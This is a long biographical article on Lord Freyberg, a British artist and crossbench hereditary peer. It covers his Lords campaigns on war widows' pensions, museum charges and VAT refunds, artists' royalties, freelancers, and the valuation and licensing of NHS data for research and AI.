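# Lord Freyberg: artist, crossbench peer and advocate for creators' copyright in the age of AI

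## An artist with an inherited seat in the House of Lords

Valerian Freyberg, 3rd Baron Freyberg (born 15 December 1970), is a British artist and a former member of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. He inherited his title in 1993 and sat in the Lords without belonging to a party from 1994 until hereditary membership ended on 29 April 2026. He spoke in the Lords about museums and artists' incomes, later about the value of public health data, and in his last years as a member about the use of creative work to train AI systems. He thought this use should require the artist's consent and that the artist should be paid for it.

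Lord Freyberg went to Eton and then to Camberwell College of Arts in London, where he took an honours degree in 1994, when he was already a peer. He completed a master's degree at the Slade School of Fine Art, also in London, in 2006. The Cobbold Family History Trust's genealogical page *Valerian Bernard FREYBERG 3rd Baron Freyberg* gives his occupation as "Sculptor and Cross bench Peer" but names no works or exhibitions. In June 2025 he described himself to the House as a former craft practitioner, which suggests that he had stopped making craft work by then. He also declared an interest as an artist member of the Design and Artists Copyright Society (DACS), a not-for-profit body that represents visual artists' copyright by licensing the reproduction of their work and passing the royalties on to them. Members of the Lords have to declare such interests so that listeners know when a speaker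 might gain from a proposal.

Freyberg inherited his title when his father died, on 2 May 1993 according to the Cobbold Family History Trust. UK Parliament's *Lord Freyberg* dates his membership of the Lords from 7 March 1994, though he first took his seat on 12 July of that year. He was then a hereditary peer, and until 1999 an inherited title usually carried a seat in the House. Most other members were life peers, who are appointed and cannot pass on their titles. They became the majority only after 1999. Freyberg joined the crossbenchers, a group of members who belong to no political party, so he had no party whip telling him how to vote and could not rely on a party's votes for support.

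### How the Lords changes a bill

That second point matters because of how the House works. A bill becomes law only when both Houses have agreed on the same text. In the Lords, members first debate its principle at second reading. At committee stage they go through it clause by clause, and any member can propose an amendment, even with little support. Many are probing amendments, meant to make a minister explain the law rather than to be voted on. A member who dislikes the explanation can come back at report stage and force a vote, called a division. Third reading is mostly for tidying up the text.

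Winning a vote in the Lords is easier than getting the Commons to agree to the change. The government normally has a majority in the Commons, and Actuarial Post's *Government face headache over multiple Pensions Bill defeats* lists its options after a Lords defeat: accept the amendment, offer an alternative that meets some of the concern, or reject it and send the bill back. If the two Houses still disagree, the bill passes between them until they settle on a text, a stage known as ping-pong. The Lords usually gives way, because its members are unelected and the Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949 allow the Commons to pass most bills without its consent after a delay of about a year. The Commons can also reject an amendment simply because it would cost public money.

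Freyberg tested all of this early, and on a subject far from art.

### The war widows' clause of 1995

He made his maiden speech on 24 January 1995, aged 24, at the second reading of a large pensions bill the government had drafted after the Maxwell pension fund scandal. In Hansard (1995), the official report of Parliament's debates, he concedes that the choice was odd, since "my chief interest is in the arts". He chose the bill because his father and grandfather had been in the Army, and his mother and grandmother were service widows. He said he had only recently learnt how badly off many such women were.

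Freyberg described three groups. War widows, whose husbands had died in battle or from causes attributed to their service, had a reasonable pension, but they lost all of it if they remarried or the authorities found them to be living with a man. Only a few officers' widows got it back if the new husband died or the marriage failed. France, Germany, Norway and Spain restored the pension in such cases, and Belgium, Canada and several other countries never took it away. Only one in a hundred British war widows under 60 had remarried in 1993, which Freyberg blamed on the rule.

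The other two groups were widows of servicemen whose deaths the state did not attribute to active duty. A widow whose husband had died in service or retired before April 1973 received a third of his retired pay, while the lowest rate in 14 comparable schemes abroad was a half. Freyberg gave the example of a 74-year-old woman in Oxford, the widow of a Fleet Air Arm pilot who had flown in the raid on the *Tirpitz*. She received £29.06 a week after tax from the Ministry of Defence and still worked. A woman who had married a serviceman after his retirement got no such pension unless he had served beyond 1978.

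Campaigners supplied the research and public pressure behind this case, and Freyberg's seat in the Lords gave him the means of getting a clause into a bill. The comparison with other countries came from the Officers' Pensions Society, which was campaigning with the War Widows' Association. A Labour MP, Alf Morris, had also tabled a motion in the Commons. When Freyberg moved his first amendments, on 21 February, Morris, New and colleagues (1995) explained his plan and why they supported it in *Bill for war widows*, a letter to the *Independent*.

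The vote was almost certainly on Tuesday 14 March 1995. Hansard's *Lords Sitting of 14 March 1995 Series 5 Vol. 562* (1995) shows five divisions on the bill that day, and Hansard's *Mr Valerian Freyberg* shows four speeches by him. The Independent's *Pensions for divorced* (1995), published on Saturday 18 March, lists the war widows' vote among the government's defeats that week. Freyberg's new clause addressed only part of the first of the three grievances. A war widow would still lose her pension on remarrying, but she could have it back if the second marriage ended.

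Ministers offered an alternative more generous than the original. On 24 April the Social Security Secretary, Peter Lilley, told the Commons that he would restore the pension to women widowed a second time, divorced or legally separated, at a cost of about £40 million a year. Hansard (1995) records the Conservative MP Winston Churchill thanking the government for agreeing to Freyberg's amendment. In *Equal retirement age agreed*, Cusick (1995) wrote in the *Independent* that Lilley had presented a Lords defeat as patriotic generosity. Labour's spokesman, Donald Dewar, said that only the government front bench had voted against the clause, and he suspected that the coming 50th anniversary of the end of the war was a large part of the reason for the change.

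The final version came back to the Lords on 12 July. The minister, Lord Mackay of Ardbrecknish, explained that Freyberg's clause had covered only the widows of members of the British forces (Hansard, 1995). The replacement added the widows of merchant seamen, of civilians killed by enemy action and of Polish servicemen who had fought under British command, as well as women who had lost more than two husbands. Mackay expected it to help some 16,500 women, at a net cost of around £45 million in a full year. More than 8,000 had applied before the bill became law. The Lords accepted it without a vote.

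Freyberg had told the House in January that reform for war widows would cost virtually nothing. He reasoned that 99 in 100 of them never remarried, so the state was paying their pensions anyway. This argument holds for women who were still drawing the pension, but it leaves out those who had already lost it by remarrying. In a written answer in Hansard, a minister said that 48,405 women were drawing a war widow's pension in March 1995, and estimated that another 45,000 would have been if they had not remarried. The 16,500 presumably came from that second group. At almost £143 a week each, their pensions would come to about £123 million a year, so the net figure must allow for a good deal of other state support that they would stop receiving.

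The rule itself lasted another twenty years. In July 2000 the Commons rejected a Lords clause on the subject, but Hansard (2000) records ministers promising to let the widows and widowers of service personnel keep their attributable pensions on remarriage. The War Widows' Association's *WWA Committee statement on war widow pension lump sum announcement* dates the general right to keep the pension for life to 2015, but that change excluded women who had remarried before April 2015.

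### The same method, nine years later

The service widows got nothing from the 1995 clause, and in 2004 Freyberg tried again for those who had married after their husbands retired. On 15 September he moved a new clause to the Armed Forces (Pensions and Compensation) Bill that would have given them a full pension if they had married before the serviceman's 60th birthday. UK Parliament's *Armed Forces (Pensions and Compensation) Bill* (2004) records that the clause passed by 111 votes to 110, defeating the government. The Commons removed it because it would involve a charge on public funds, and gave no other reason. Freyberg then limited his proposal to widows and widowers over 75, and on 2 November the Lords backed him again, by 149 votes to 126 according to UK Parliament. The Commons rejected this version too, giving the same one-line reason.

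On 17 November he stopped because the session was about to end, the bill contained improvements that serving personnel wanted, and, as he says in Hansard (2004), he had never meant to hold it up. He got an offer of a meeting with ministers, who said they were open-minded about further help for the older widows. Lady Saltoun, a fellow crossbencher, told him he was better off losing because the narrower clause was "too little and too late", and if it had passed he would have struggled to raise the matter again soon.

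The arguments in 1995 and 2004 were much the same, but the political circumstances differed. In 1995 an anniversary was approaching, and the government found it embarrassing to be mean to war widows in particular. The service widows were, in Freyberg's phrase, a "less emotive group". Labour also supported him in opposition in 1995 but voted him down in government in 2004, while the Conservatives went from opposing him in government to supporting him in opposition. The defence minister, Lord Bach, had looked up the old voting lists and remarked that a number of peers on both sides seemed to have changed their positions since 1995, but that Freyberg had not.

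### The 1999 election and the end of the hereditary seats

Between those two campaigns, Freyberg had to win an election to keep his seat. The House of Lords Act 1999 removed most hereditary peers but let 92 stay. The Electoral Reform Society, which campaigns for an elected second chamber, puts the number removed at 667 in its *Briefing on Hereditary Peers and Hereditary Peer By-Elections* (2021). Two of those who stayed held ceremonial offices, and the other 90 were elected hereditary peers, whom members of the House chose by ballot. The whole House chose 15 of these to serve as office-holders. Hereditary peers chose the remaining 75 within their own party or group, in numbers that roughly matched each group's strength among them: 42 Conservatives, 28 crossbenchers, three Liberal Democrats and two Labour peers.

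The Clerk of the Parliaments read out the results of the election for 75 hereditary peers on 5 November 1999. Crossbench peers each voted for several candidates, and Hansard records that 82 of the 105 who cast valid ballots chose Freyberg, then 28 years old. He came second among the 28 crossbenchers elected, three votes behind Baroness Darcy de Knayth and one ahead of Lord St John of Bletso. The last successful candidate had 45 votes. Elected hereditary peers kept their seats for life, so Freyberg never had to stand again. Later that month he joined the committee that looked after the Lords' art collection.

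Defenders of the arrangement argued first that it was meant to be temporary. Ministers had agreed in 1999 that the 92 hereditary peers should remain until a fuller reform of the House, which never came. Defenders also valued the independence of these members, who owed their seats to no party leader, and there is some evidence for it. Days after the election, hereditary peers led a revolt over war widows' pensions and beat the government by 150 votes to 143. The Independent's *Darling accused of 'major political miscalculation'* reported that they did so despite warnings that ministers might withdraw the deal that let them stay. But members can be independent without inheriting their seats. Since 2000 a commission has recommended non-party life peers, who are as free of the whips as Freyberg was.

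The case against hereditary seats was partly about principle, that nobody should inherit a say in making law, and partly about how the system had come to work. When an elected hereditary peer died or retired, a by-election filled the place, and only people with hereditary titles could stand. The Electoral Reform Society found that the average electorate was 33 in contests where only one group voted. The smallest electorate was three, in a Labour contest with 11 candidates. Only one of the 204 people on the register of possible candidates in 2021 was a woman, because most titles pass down the male line. No women remained among the hereditary members. Of the 89 hereditary peers then eligible to sit, 47 were Conservatives and four were Labour.

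There were enough hereditary peers to decide votes, including one of Freyberg's. In September 2004 he won a division by a single vote. About thirty of the 111 peers on his side were elected hereditary peers, compared with one on the government's side. Without them the clause would have failed easily. Someone who cared about the widows could count that in favour of the hereditary seats, but a Labour minister could fairly reply that peers who owed their seats to birth had defeated an elected government.

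The House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026 abolished the remaining hereditary seats, and Freyberg's membership ended on 29 April 2026, after 32 years. A life peerage would have allowed him to return, but in June 2026 UK Parliament still listed him as a former member.

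## Public access to art and fair pay for artists

Apart from pensions, Freyberg's questions in his early years in the Lords were mostly about art. Hansard lists 25 items under his name for 1998, nearly all of them on museums, public collections or arts funding. He argued that the public should be able to see the art it owns, and that artists should be able to make a living from their work. He worked mainly on access until 2001, but by 2025 his main concern was pay. The two aims can conflict, because a museum that gives away images of its collection widens access but may deprive living artists of fees.

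### Charges, loans and the Bowes Museum

In December 1995, while peers were questioning a minister about cuts to museum grants, Freyberg began a question with "does the Minister agree", but other members shouted that time was up, according to Hansard (1995). In July 1997 he asked whether grants to national museums had fallen in real terms every year since 1979. Lord McIntosh of Haringey, the Labour minister who answered most of his arts questions, replied in Hansard (1997) that the grant to 11 English museums was 78.6 per cent higher in real terms than in 1979–80. He added that the comparison was misleading because the museums had taken on the upkeep of their buildings in 1988.

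Freyberg then asked about ticket prices. According to McIntosh's figures (Hansard, 1998), the full adult price rose from £2 in 1988 to £5.95 at the Science Museum, and from £1.50 in 1984 to £5 at the National Maritime Museum. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, and most visitors paid less than the full price. When Freyberg asked whether charges had risen as grants fell, McIntosh said only that charges were a matter for each museum's trustees.

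In February 1999, Freyberg opened a debate on how the arts were governed. He cited the Buckinghamshire County Museum, which had reopened after a £4 million redevelopment and drew 66 per cent more visitors in 1998 than ten years earlier (Hansard, 1999). The county then cut the museum's budget by about 35 per cent. The museum lost six staff and introduced admission charges, and its former director had six months to look into turning it into a charitable trust. Freyberg thought such trusts were risky without an endowment or a guaranteed grant. After the Museum of Kent Life became a trust, its council grant fell by half in four years.

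He also asked about art that the public owned but could not easily see. Ministers hang works from the Government Art Collection in their offices, along with some loans from national museums. In March 1998 Freyberg asked how anyone else could view the loans. McIntosh replied that visitors to the buildings saw them, and that people with a particular need, such as research or a family connection, could write to the department, which would decide (Hansard, 1998). The next day, Freyberg asked for a review of the practice of borrowing public art "for the adornment of government ministries and private offices", and McIntosh said no (Hansard, 1998). That September the Collection opened its own premises to the general public for the first time, though this did not give access to works hanging elsewhere, such as in Downing Street. The Government Art Collection's *Annual Report and Acquisitions 1997-1999*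 (2019) attributes the opening to the government's aim of broadening access.

Newspapers had reported that the Bowes Museum in County Durham, which was short of money, might sell some works from its public collection. Freyberg asked what the government would do to give such collections legal protection. In Hansard (1998), McIntosh denied that anyone meant to sell and announced a review by Richard Foster, the director of the national museums on Merseyside. When Freyberg pressed him, he confirmed that the government still regarded museum collections as "inalienable cultural assets". He did not promise legislation but said his department was considering recommendations. In November Freyberg asked for the review. McIntosh had no plans to publish it but agreed, in Hansard, to put a copy without the confidential material in Parliament's libraries.

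Freyberg had a small say over a public collection until 2002 as a member of the Lords Works of Art Committee. According to a written answer in Hansard (2000), officials consulted an advisory panel before moving one of the House's major works, and asked the people who used the rooms before moving a minor one.

### VAT and free museums

Freyberg made the most progress on the VAT rules for museums. A business adds VAT to what it sells and claims back the VAT on what it buys. Museums that charged for entry counted as businesses, so they could reclaim the VAT on building work, repairs and acquisitions, while free museums could reclaim only the part that related to their shops, cafés or paid exhibitions. The government wanted free entry at all national museums by 2001, but its tax rules gave them a financial incentive to charge.

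Lord Freyberg had been asking about this since November 1998, when he asked whether the grants for free entry would make up for lost ticket income and lost VAT. McIntosh replied that officials were still working on it (Hansard, 1998). A year later McIntosh estimated the lost ticket income at £22 million, but he still could not give a figure for the VAT (Hansard, 1999).

On 29 March 2000 Freyberg led a debate on a solution devised by the National Art Collections Fund, a charity that helps museums buy art. Section 33 of the VAT Act 1994 already allowed local authorities, the BBC and a few other bodies to reclaim VAT, and the Treasury could add national museums by order, without a new Act. Freyberg said that four large free museums would get back about £3.1 million a year between them (Hansard, 2000). Lord Strabolgi said that a gallery buying a contemporary painting for £200,000 also had to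 pay £35,000 in VAT. Lord Crickhowell said that the national museums in Wales gained about twice as much from reclaiming VAT as they took in admissions, so dropping charges would have cost them far more than their ticket income.

McIntosh refused. "This is not an anomaly of VAT—this is VAT", he told the House, since the tax is meant to fall on the final, non-business buyer. He said that Section 33 was, with a few exceptions, for bodies that could raise money from local taxation. If museums were included, other public bodies would want the same, at a cost of perhaps £50 million to £70 million. He put the cost for museums alone at around £30 million. He also argued that the Treasury already allowed for VAT when it set museum grants, so a refund would not give museums extra money.

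This last argument is better than his critics allowed, because a government can always give a refund and then cut the grant. But it does not address the incentive to keep charging, since a museum that stopped would lose its refund whatever the overall level of funding. McIntosh also conceded that the extra grants were unlikely to cover the whole loss. Freyberg replied that a Treasury minister had turned down the same request in 1984 because grants already covered the VAT, and had not said that the law prevented it. He asked whether the government was unable to add the museums or unwilling to.

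A year later the government changed its mind. McIntosh told Freyberg on 12 March 2001, in an answer recorded in Hansard (2001), that the Budget had created a scheme for the main national museums to offer free entry and still recover their VAT, at a cost of about £15 million a year. That was half of McIntosh's earlier figure and about five times Freyberg's, which had covered only four museums. The Treasury addressed the concern about other public bodies by leaving Section 33 unchanged and writing a new Section 33A with its own list of named museums. Freyberg can take only part of the credit, because the idea was the charity's and many peers had pressed for it.

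He then asked what it would cost to include free university museums, and McIntosh replied that nobody had made an estimate (Hansard, 2001). Several university museums joined the scheme from August 2004, according to the list in HMRC's *VAT Refund Scheme for museums and galleries (VAT Notice 998)*, and other free museums have been able to apply since 2016. Visits to national museums rose from 24 million in 1997–98 to over 30 million within a few years. The UK Government's *Response to the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee* attributes this rise to free entry as a whole.

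Freyberg returned to the subject on 27 April 2026, two days before he lost his seat, when ministers were considering charges for overseas visitors. He pointed out that HMRC counts admission as free only if people can walk in without booking, and asked whether the department had taken legal advice on the risk that charging foreigners would lose museums their VAT refund altogether. In Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Lord Freyberg and Baroness Twycross* (2026), Baroness Twycross, the minister, replied that officials were working on the effects with the Treasury, but did not say whether the department had taken advice. Freyberg's question was fair, because HMRC's notice requires free entry for "the public" and does not deal with museums that charge only some visitors. Westminster Brief's *National Museums and Galleries* (2026) records that, in the same exchange, Twycross ruled out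 charges for UK residents and expected no conclusions before the autumn.

Access can also mean access to images of the art. In September 2018 Freyberg called a debate on the fees museums charge for images of their works. Art History News' *Museum image fees (ctd.)* (2018) describes it as the first debate in Parliament on the subject. He wanted museums to be more generous, especially for education. With an old master, only the museum's income is at stake, but if the artist is alive, somebody also has to decide what the artist should get.

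### The artist's resale right

Freyberg had raised that question 20 years earlier. In December 1998 he asked whether ministers approved of the Arts Council leasing works from its collection to a Marriott hotel in London. In Hansard (1998), McIntosh called the lease exceptional and said it set no precedent. Freyberg also asked whether living artists who had donated work to a public collection would share the profits from such a lease. Another minister, Lord Simon of Highbury, replied in Hansard that copyright law lets artists control the rental of their work, but that a donor's share would depend on the terms of the gift. An artist who had signed away those rights would presumably receive nothing from the lease.

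In September 2001 Freyberg asked about the artist's resale right, or droit de suite, which gives artists a share of the price when their work is resold. Without it, a painter who sells a picture cheaply early on can get nothing when collectors later resell it for much more. European law was about to require the right in every member state, and he asked when it would reach Britain, how the government would tell people about it, and what the rates were.

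Lord Sainsbury of Turville gave the resale royalty rates in Hansard (2001). The artist receives 4 per cent of the first €50,000 of the resale price, 3 per cent of the part between €50,000 and €200,000, and smaller shares above that. On a painting resold for €100,000, the artist would get €2,000 on the first half and €1,500 on the second, or €3,500 in all. The total cannot exceed €12,500, which is reached at a price of €2 million. The royalty depends on the price, not the profit, so it is due even if the seller makes a loss.

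The government had fought the plan. In 1998 a trade minister estimated in Hansard that British dealers and auctioneers could lose up to £68 million a year and 5,000 jobs as sales moved abroad, while artists across the EU would gain £9.8 million at best. Those two figures cannot both come true, because artists would gain that much only if no sales moved. A better objection is that most of the money would go to the heirs of dead artists, about 85 per cent of it according to Antiques Trade Gazette. The government at first limited the right to living artists.

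Freyberg does not give his view of the resale right in his questions, or in Hansard (2004), where he asks how the preparations were going. His background makes it likely that he supported the right, but he called it a "levy", and an art dealer worried about the cost could have asked the same questions. Lord Strabolgi attacked droit de suite in the 1999 arts debate, but Freyberg did not mention it in his opening speech.

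### The smart fund

His position on paying artists for digital copies is much clearer. On 28 January 2025 he spoke for an amendment by the Labour peer Lord Bassam on a proposed "smart fund". People constantly save pictures, music and text to their phones and laptops, and nobody could license every copy. Manufacturers would instead pay a small part of each device's value into the fund once, when the device is sold, and copyright societies would distribute the money to creators. ArtsProfessional put the charge at up to 3 per cent. DACS's *Extending collective licensing* explains that an independent panel would divide the proceeds between industries according to how much people used their content. CEPIC's *Culture Media and Sport Committee recommends implementation of Smart Fund to support UK creators* estimates the proceeds at £250 million to £300 million a year.

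Freyberg's example was the Netherlands, where museum visitors photograph works they might once have bought as postcards. Pictoright, DACS's Dutch partner, runs a private copying scheme that pays artists for such pictures. In Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025) he calls this a "proven model", but does not say how much Dutch artists received. He also cited a 2022 YouGov survey, commissioned by DACS, which found that 63 per cent of people downloaded cultural content for free and 72 per cent supported paying artists when their work was shared digitally. That is some evidence of goodwill, though people may be less willing to pay more for a phone to fund those payments.

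A 3 per cent charge on an £800 phone would be £24, and raising £300 million would take £10 billion of sales. DACS points to research showing that device prices would not rise. Wiggin's *Private copying schemes* reports that a study by CISAC, the international confederation of copyright societies, found "a minimal impact on the livelihoods of consumers". DACS and CISAC both represent the people who would receive the money. If prices stayed the same, manufacturers would pay the charge out of their profits and would have good reason to resist it. If prices rose, buyers would pay it, including those who never copied any pictures.

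The minister had met the amendment's supporters before the debate. The Earl of Clancarty, a crossbencher and artist who often worked with Freyberg, told the House that DACS, the government and the Intellectual Property Office had begun talks. The Commons culture committee had also recommended a scheme. According to the law firm Wiggin, Britain still had no scheme after CISAC published its 2024 figures.

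### Freelancers and the organisations that hire them

Royalties are only part of an artist's income. Freyberg said in November 2024, according to Parallel Parliament, that many visual artists earned far below the minimum wage. Speaking about the Employment Rights Bill, he said that more than a third of people in the creative industries were freelance and declared that he was one himself, Parallel Parliament records. The bill offered freelancers written contracts and protection from blacklisting, but it didn't guarantee fair pay or give them a way to enforce payment when it was late. He backed a freelance commissioner to represent them in government.

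Lord Freyberg said that a blanket change turning freelancers into employees could do real harm, and that any reform had to protect their intellectual property. In British law an employer normally owns the copyright in what an employee makes at work, while a freelancer normally keeps it. An artist who became an employee could therefore gain sick pay but lose the right to license the pictures they made in the job.

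He also worried about the employers. Tate had cut nearly 7 per cent of its workforce, and the Royal Academy had warned of cuts of 18 per cent. Freyberg wanted the new rights phased in and more public money to go with them, though he did not say how much. Without the money, he thought, some arts bodies would offer less work or close.

He raised these concerns three times in June 2025. On 5 June he supported Clancarty's call for a review of the rules on casting directories. The actors' union Equity had gone to court over the fees that one directory, Spotlight, charged performers. Freyberg left the case to the courts but asked whether the law still suited online casting. On 12 June he opened a debate on government support for craft, and the next speaker praised his emphasis on its economic value. On 16 June he introduced his own amendments on arts organisations, supported by Clancarty and by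 one Green and one Conservative peer. At the end he thanked the minister for a "very helpful answer".

In his last months in the House, Freyberg sought legal protection for music venues. When developers build flats beside a venue, the new residents may complain about the noise, and the venue may have to pay for soundproofing or close. Under the "agent of change" principle, the developer has to deal with the problem. Ministers accepted the principle and planned to apply it through policy, but Freyberg argued in Parallel Parliament's *English Devolution and Community Empowerment Bill* that councils could ignore guidance, so the principle needed the force of law. Clancarty said that Scotland had already made it a legal requirement, and that the Music Venue Trust found it worked well there.

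## Who should benefit from public health data

Freyberg came to AI policy through health data as well as art. On 6 September 2018 he led a debate in the Lords on how NHS data could improve the nation's health. He said he had taken up the subject because poor data had held back his late sister's care (Hansard, 2018). The NHS had 70 years of records on a whole population. He wanted researchers to use them to find new treatments, and hospitals to use them to check continually whether patients were getting good care. He said such checks might save tens of thousands or even hundreds of thousands of lives a year in cancer alone, depending on which expert one asked. The higher figure is impossible if he meant Britain, where cancer kills fewer than 200,000 people a year.

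### The 2018 debate

Freyberg's main example of what the data could do was an AI system that Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and Google's AI company DeepMind had built using NHS data. It could recommend how to refer patients with more than 50 eye diseases as accurately as leading doctors. He welcomed the software but objected to how hospitals made such deals. Each NHS trust, the body that runs a hospital or group of hospitals, negotiated for itself, and some bartered their data away. He called this "giving away the family's digital silver". Lord Mitchell, who had worked with him on the subject for months, said in Hansard (2018) that the trusts had overlooked that the money was in the finished algorithms, which a company could sell to hospitals, drug companies and insurers worldwide.

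Freyberg called for a national strategy in which the government would decide what it hoped to gain from the data, pay to clean it up, set standards for data-sharing agreements and give trusts a team of commercial negotiators. Without one, he feared, the best-equipped hospitals would keep the gains and hesitate to link their records with anyone else's. He also thought Britain was spending too little. Israel was putting about £231 million (£29 a head) into a similar project for 8 million people. British ministers had recently announced half that amount for 65 million people, or less than £2 a head.

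He did not want the NHS simply to sell its data to the highest bidder, which he thought would favour American technology companies and bring only a short-term gain. The return for sharing the data could include cheaper drugs, research jobs, or the right for every part of the NHS to use whatever a company had built with it.

Lord O'Shaughnessy, the health minister, agreed with much of this. He expected AI to transform the prevention, diagnosis and treatment of disease, and said in Hansard's *NHS* (2018) that the NHS had to get a fair share of the benefits. He thought people now saw data as a form of capital that the NHS invested in a company. He cited Sensyne Health, a medical AI firm that had given hospital trusts shares and royalties. Freyberg had also praised the firm, and Mitchell had declared that he owned shares in it. O'Shaughnessy had published a code of conduct for such partnerships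 the day before, and he promised that the NHS's long-term plan would cover the value of data. Freyberg replied that the code was "fine words with no delivery teeth", and that companies would steamroller the trusts unless the trusts had expert help from the centre.

For more than six years Lord Freyberg argued, with small changes, that the state should work out what NHS data is worth, license it openly and secure a return for the public. He reasoned that the data is valuable, that taxpayers have paid to collect and store it, and that companies can make a profit by using it.

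That conclusion needs a further argument, because governments sometimes pay for things and then give them away when free use does more good. Lord Macpherson, a former Treasury official, said the government had faced this choice with Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency, and had been right to move towards open access. He was undecided about charging for health data, though he thought the NHS could get far better terms by negotiating as one body. Freyberg provided the further argument in a later speech, saying that if companies got the data cheaply, they might turn it into treatments the NHS could hardly afford and pay their taxes abroad. This is a fair reason to treat patient records differently from maps, since the NHS is both the source of the data and a likely buyer of the resulting treatments.

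### Trade deals and medicines law

In July 2019 Freyberg applied the argument to the trade deals Britain hoped to make after leaving the EU. The Health Secretary had told the Commons that the NHS was "not on the table" in talks with the United States. In Hansard's *NHS* (2019), Freyberg answered that this was little comfort, because the NHS did not strictly own the data and the Health Secretary had no real control over it in trade negotiations. New regulations would let the Culture Secretary decide which countries protected personal data well enough to receive it from Britain. Freyberg feared that the government would use health data as a bargaining chip. He asked it to keep NHS data out of these deals until it had consulted the public and committed to openness, and warned that patients might otherwise opt out in large numbers.

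He raised the same concern in January 2021, at the report stage of the Medicines and Medical Devices Bill. Ministers had agreed to require consent before anyone shared patient information abroad. According to Hansard's *Medicines and Medical Devices Bill* (2021), Freyberg backed further amendments by Baroness Thornton, a Labour frontbencher, that would have limited such sharing to patient safety. Lord Lansley, a Conservative, objected that if the law singled out drug safety, other good reasons for sharing, such as research and public health, would seem to count for less. This objection is difficult for Freyberg because he had spent years asking for more research.

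Two months earlier he had proposed his own amendments to the bill, on AI in medical devices. The legal definition of a device dated from 2002, and its last update, in 2007, had only added the word "software". Some newer products keep changing as they take in data, so a regulator may approve one version without knowing how a later one will behave. He also worried that trade deals might protect algorithms as trade secrets, which would make them harder to inspect. He asked for a review of the definition within 12 months and withdrew the amendment when the minister offered a public consultation.

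In January 2020 ministers were recruiting staff for a national centre that would give NHS bodies legal and commercial advice on data deals, meeting one of Lord Freyberg's 2018 demands.

### Sovereign data assets

Baroness Kidron, a fellow crossbencher, proposed the most detailed version of the plan as Amendment 211 to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which later became the main focus of the dispute over AI and copyright. The amendment, which the Lords debated in committee on 18 December 2024, would have let ministers designate public datasets as "sovereign data assets". The explanatory note in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Fourth Marshalled List of Amendments* gives NHS records, geospatial data and the BBC's multimedia data as examples.

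The amendment would have required ministers to set up a transparent licensing system and report to Parliament every year on what the data was worth and what return they expected. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending, would have reviewed the system annually. In choosing datasets, ministers would have had to consider privacy, storage in the UK, and better terms for public employees, researchers and companies based there. But the amendment did not oblige anyone to pay for the data, nor did it direct any of the money to the NHS.

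Freyberg spoke for the amendment, though he had not signed it. Parallel Parliament records that he pointed out that the National Audit Office monitored the state's physical assets but nobody did the same for its data. He asked how Parliament would judge a trade deal with the United States that covered the data if there was no agreed way to value it. Lord Tarassenko, who had worked on algorithms for NHS data for 15 years, thought the matter was urgent. An NHS England official had reportedly said that the service's new national data platform would soon be used to train AI models, and had mentioned ChatGPT and Google's medical AI.

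The government replied that it was still developing its policy. Kidron tried again at report stage on 28 January 2025, with Amendment 58 on sovereign data assets and Amendment 71 on the national data library, a planned service for opening up public datasets. One supporter argued that AI companies were already keen to access NHS data, so the health service needed agreed terms before it negotiated with them (Hansard, 2025). Freyberg supported both amendments and reminded the minister, Lord Vallance, that Vallance had endorsed a call by the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, for an NHS data trust to look after the records.

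Vallance agreed with the aims and promised that the library would have "clear mechanisms for both valuation and value capture" (Hansard, 2025). But he thought it was too early to put the library into law, because the government had not settled what it would contain. The Conservative front bench also thought it was too early. Kidron withdrew the proposal without a vote, but said that managing the data would be very expensive and that the government should invest in it.

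### Where the £5 billion comes from

In both debates Freyberg cited a 2019 estimate by the consultancy Ernst & Young (EY). He said a curated NHS dataset could generate £5 billion a year for the UK and another £4.6 billion in benefits to patients. In December he introduced these figures when discussing "potential revenue streams" that the government had overlooked, which gives the wrong idea of what they measure. EY's *Realising the value of health care data* breaks them down as follows.

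| Use of the data | NHS savings, £bn a year | Patient benefits, £bn a year | Benefits begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of large datasets | 2.7 | No estimate | Year 1 |
| AI | 1.7 | 2.5 | Year 3 |
| Personalised medicine | 0.6 | 2.1 | Year 10 |
| Total | 5.0 | 4.6 | |

The £5 billion is money the NHS might save by working more efficiently, and includes no income from licences. For the largest part, £2.7 billion, EY assumed that better use of data would bring productivity gains worth 2 per cent of the NHS budget. The full benefit would take ten years or more to arrive, and EY had not yet estimated the cost of building the dataset, which it expected to be significant. The NHS would make most of these savings by using its own records well, perhaps with companies' help. The estimate therefore supports Freyberg's 2018 demand that the government pay to clean up the data more than it supports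 charging outsiders to use it.

EY separately estimated what the records might be worth to a buyer, and put the total at "several billion pounds". It took companies that already held patient records and divided each company's value by its number of records. For listed companies with records like those kept by GPs, the middle half of the results ran from £21 to £192 per record, or £1.2 billion to £10.6 billion for the UK's 55 million GP records. This range is doubtful, because the price of a company also covers its software and other business. Freyberg seems to have mixed up the two estimates in January 2020, when he told the House that EY had valued the data at £10 billion. The nearest figure in EY's paper is £9.6 billion, the sum of the yearly benefits.

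The first objection to Freyberg's plan, that nobody knows what the data is worth, is strong. He partly conceded it in December 2024, when he said it had proved hard to find a public body able or willing to guarantee value for money. He thought this was a reason to make ministers report on the data's value. A rough figure would be a poor basis for setting a price, but it might stop a trust from giving its data away for nothing.

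### Price and trust

Charging for data can also slow research. In 2018, O'Shaughnessy compared NHS data to oil and said that if the price was too high, nobody would buy it and there would be nothing to share. Freyberg had given the House an example that January, according to Hansard. The Brain Tumour Charity wanted NHS data for research, and 97 per cent of its patients wanted their data used. One NHS body asked for £100,000 a year, and another public body asked for £378 an hour for information that would be more than a year out of date.

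A licensing system designed to maximise revenue could make this worse. Freyberg did not say in these speeches who should pay how much, but there are ways to avoid the problem. Projects such as UK Biobank, which holds health data on 500,000 volunteers, have often given academics free access while charging drug companies a subscription, according to EY. The non-cash returns that Freyberg favoured would also help, since a charity could use the data without paying a large upfront fee. In 2017 he had suggested that the NHS use its records to see how well an expensive new drug worked, and pay the maker accordingly. But returns of this kind are harder to add up in an annual report to Parliament.

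Other peers objected most forcefully on the question of trust. Several brought up care.data, a failed scheme for sharing patients' records. Lord Kakkar, a surgeon, said such schemes had been well meant and legally sound but had never won public consent. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, citing the campaign group medConfidential, said NHS Digital had disregarded patients' opt-outs in two-thirds of its data releases. Both speeches are in Hansard.

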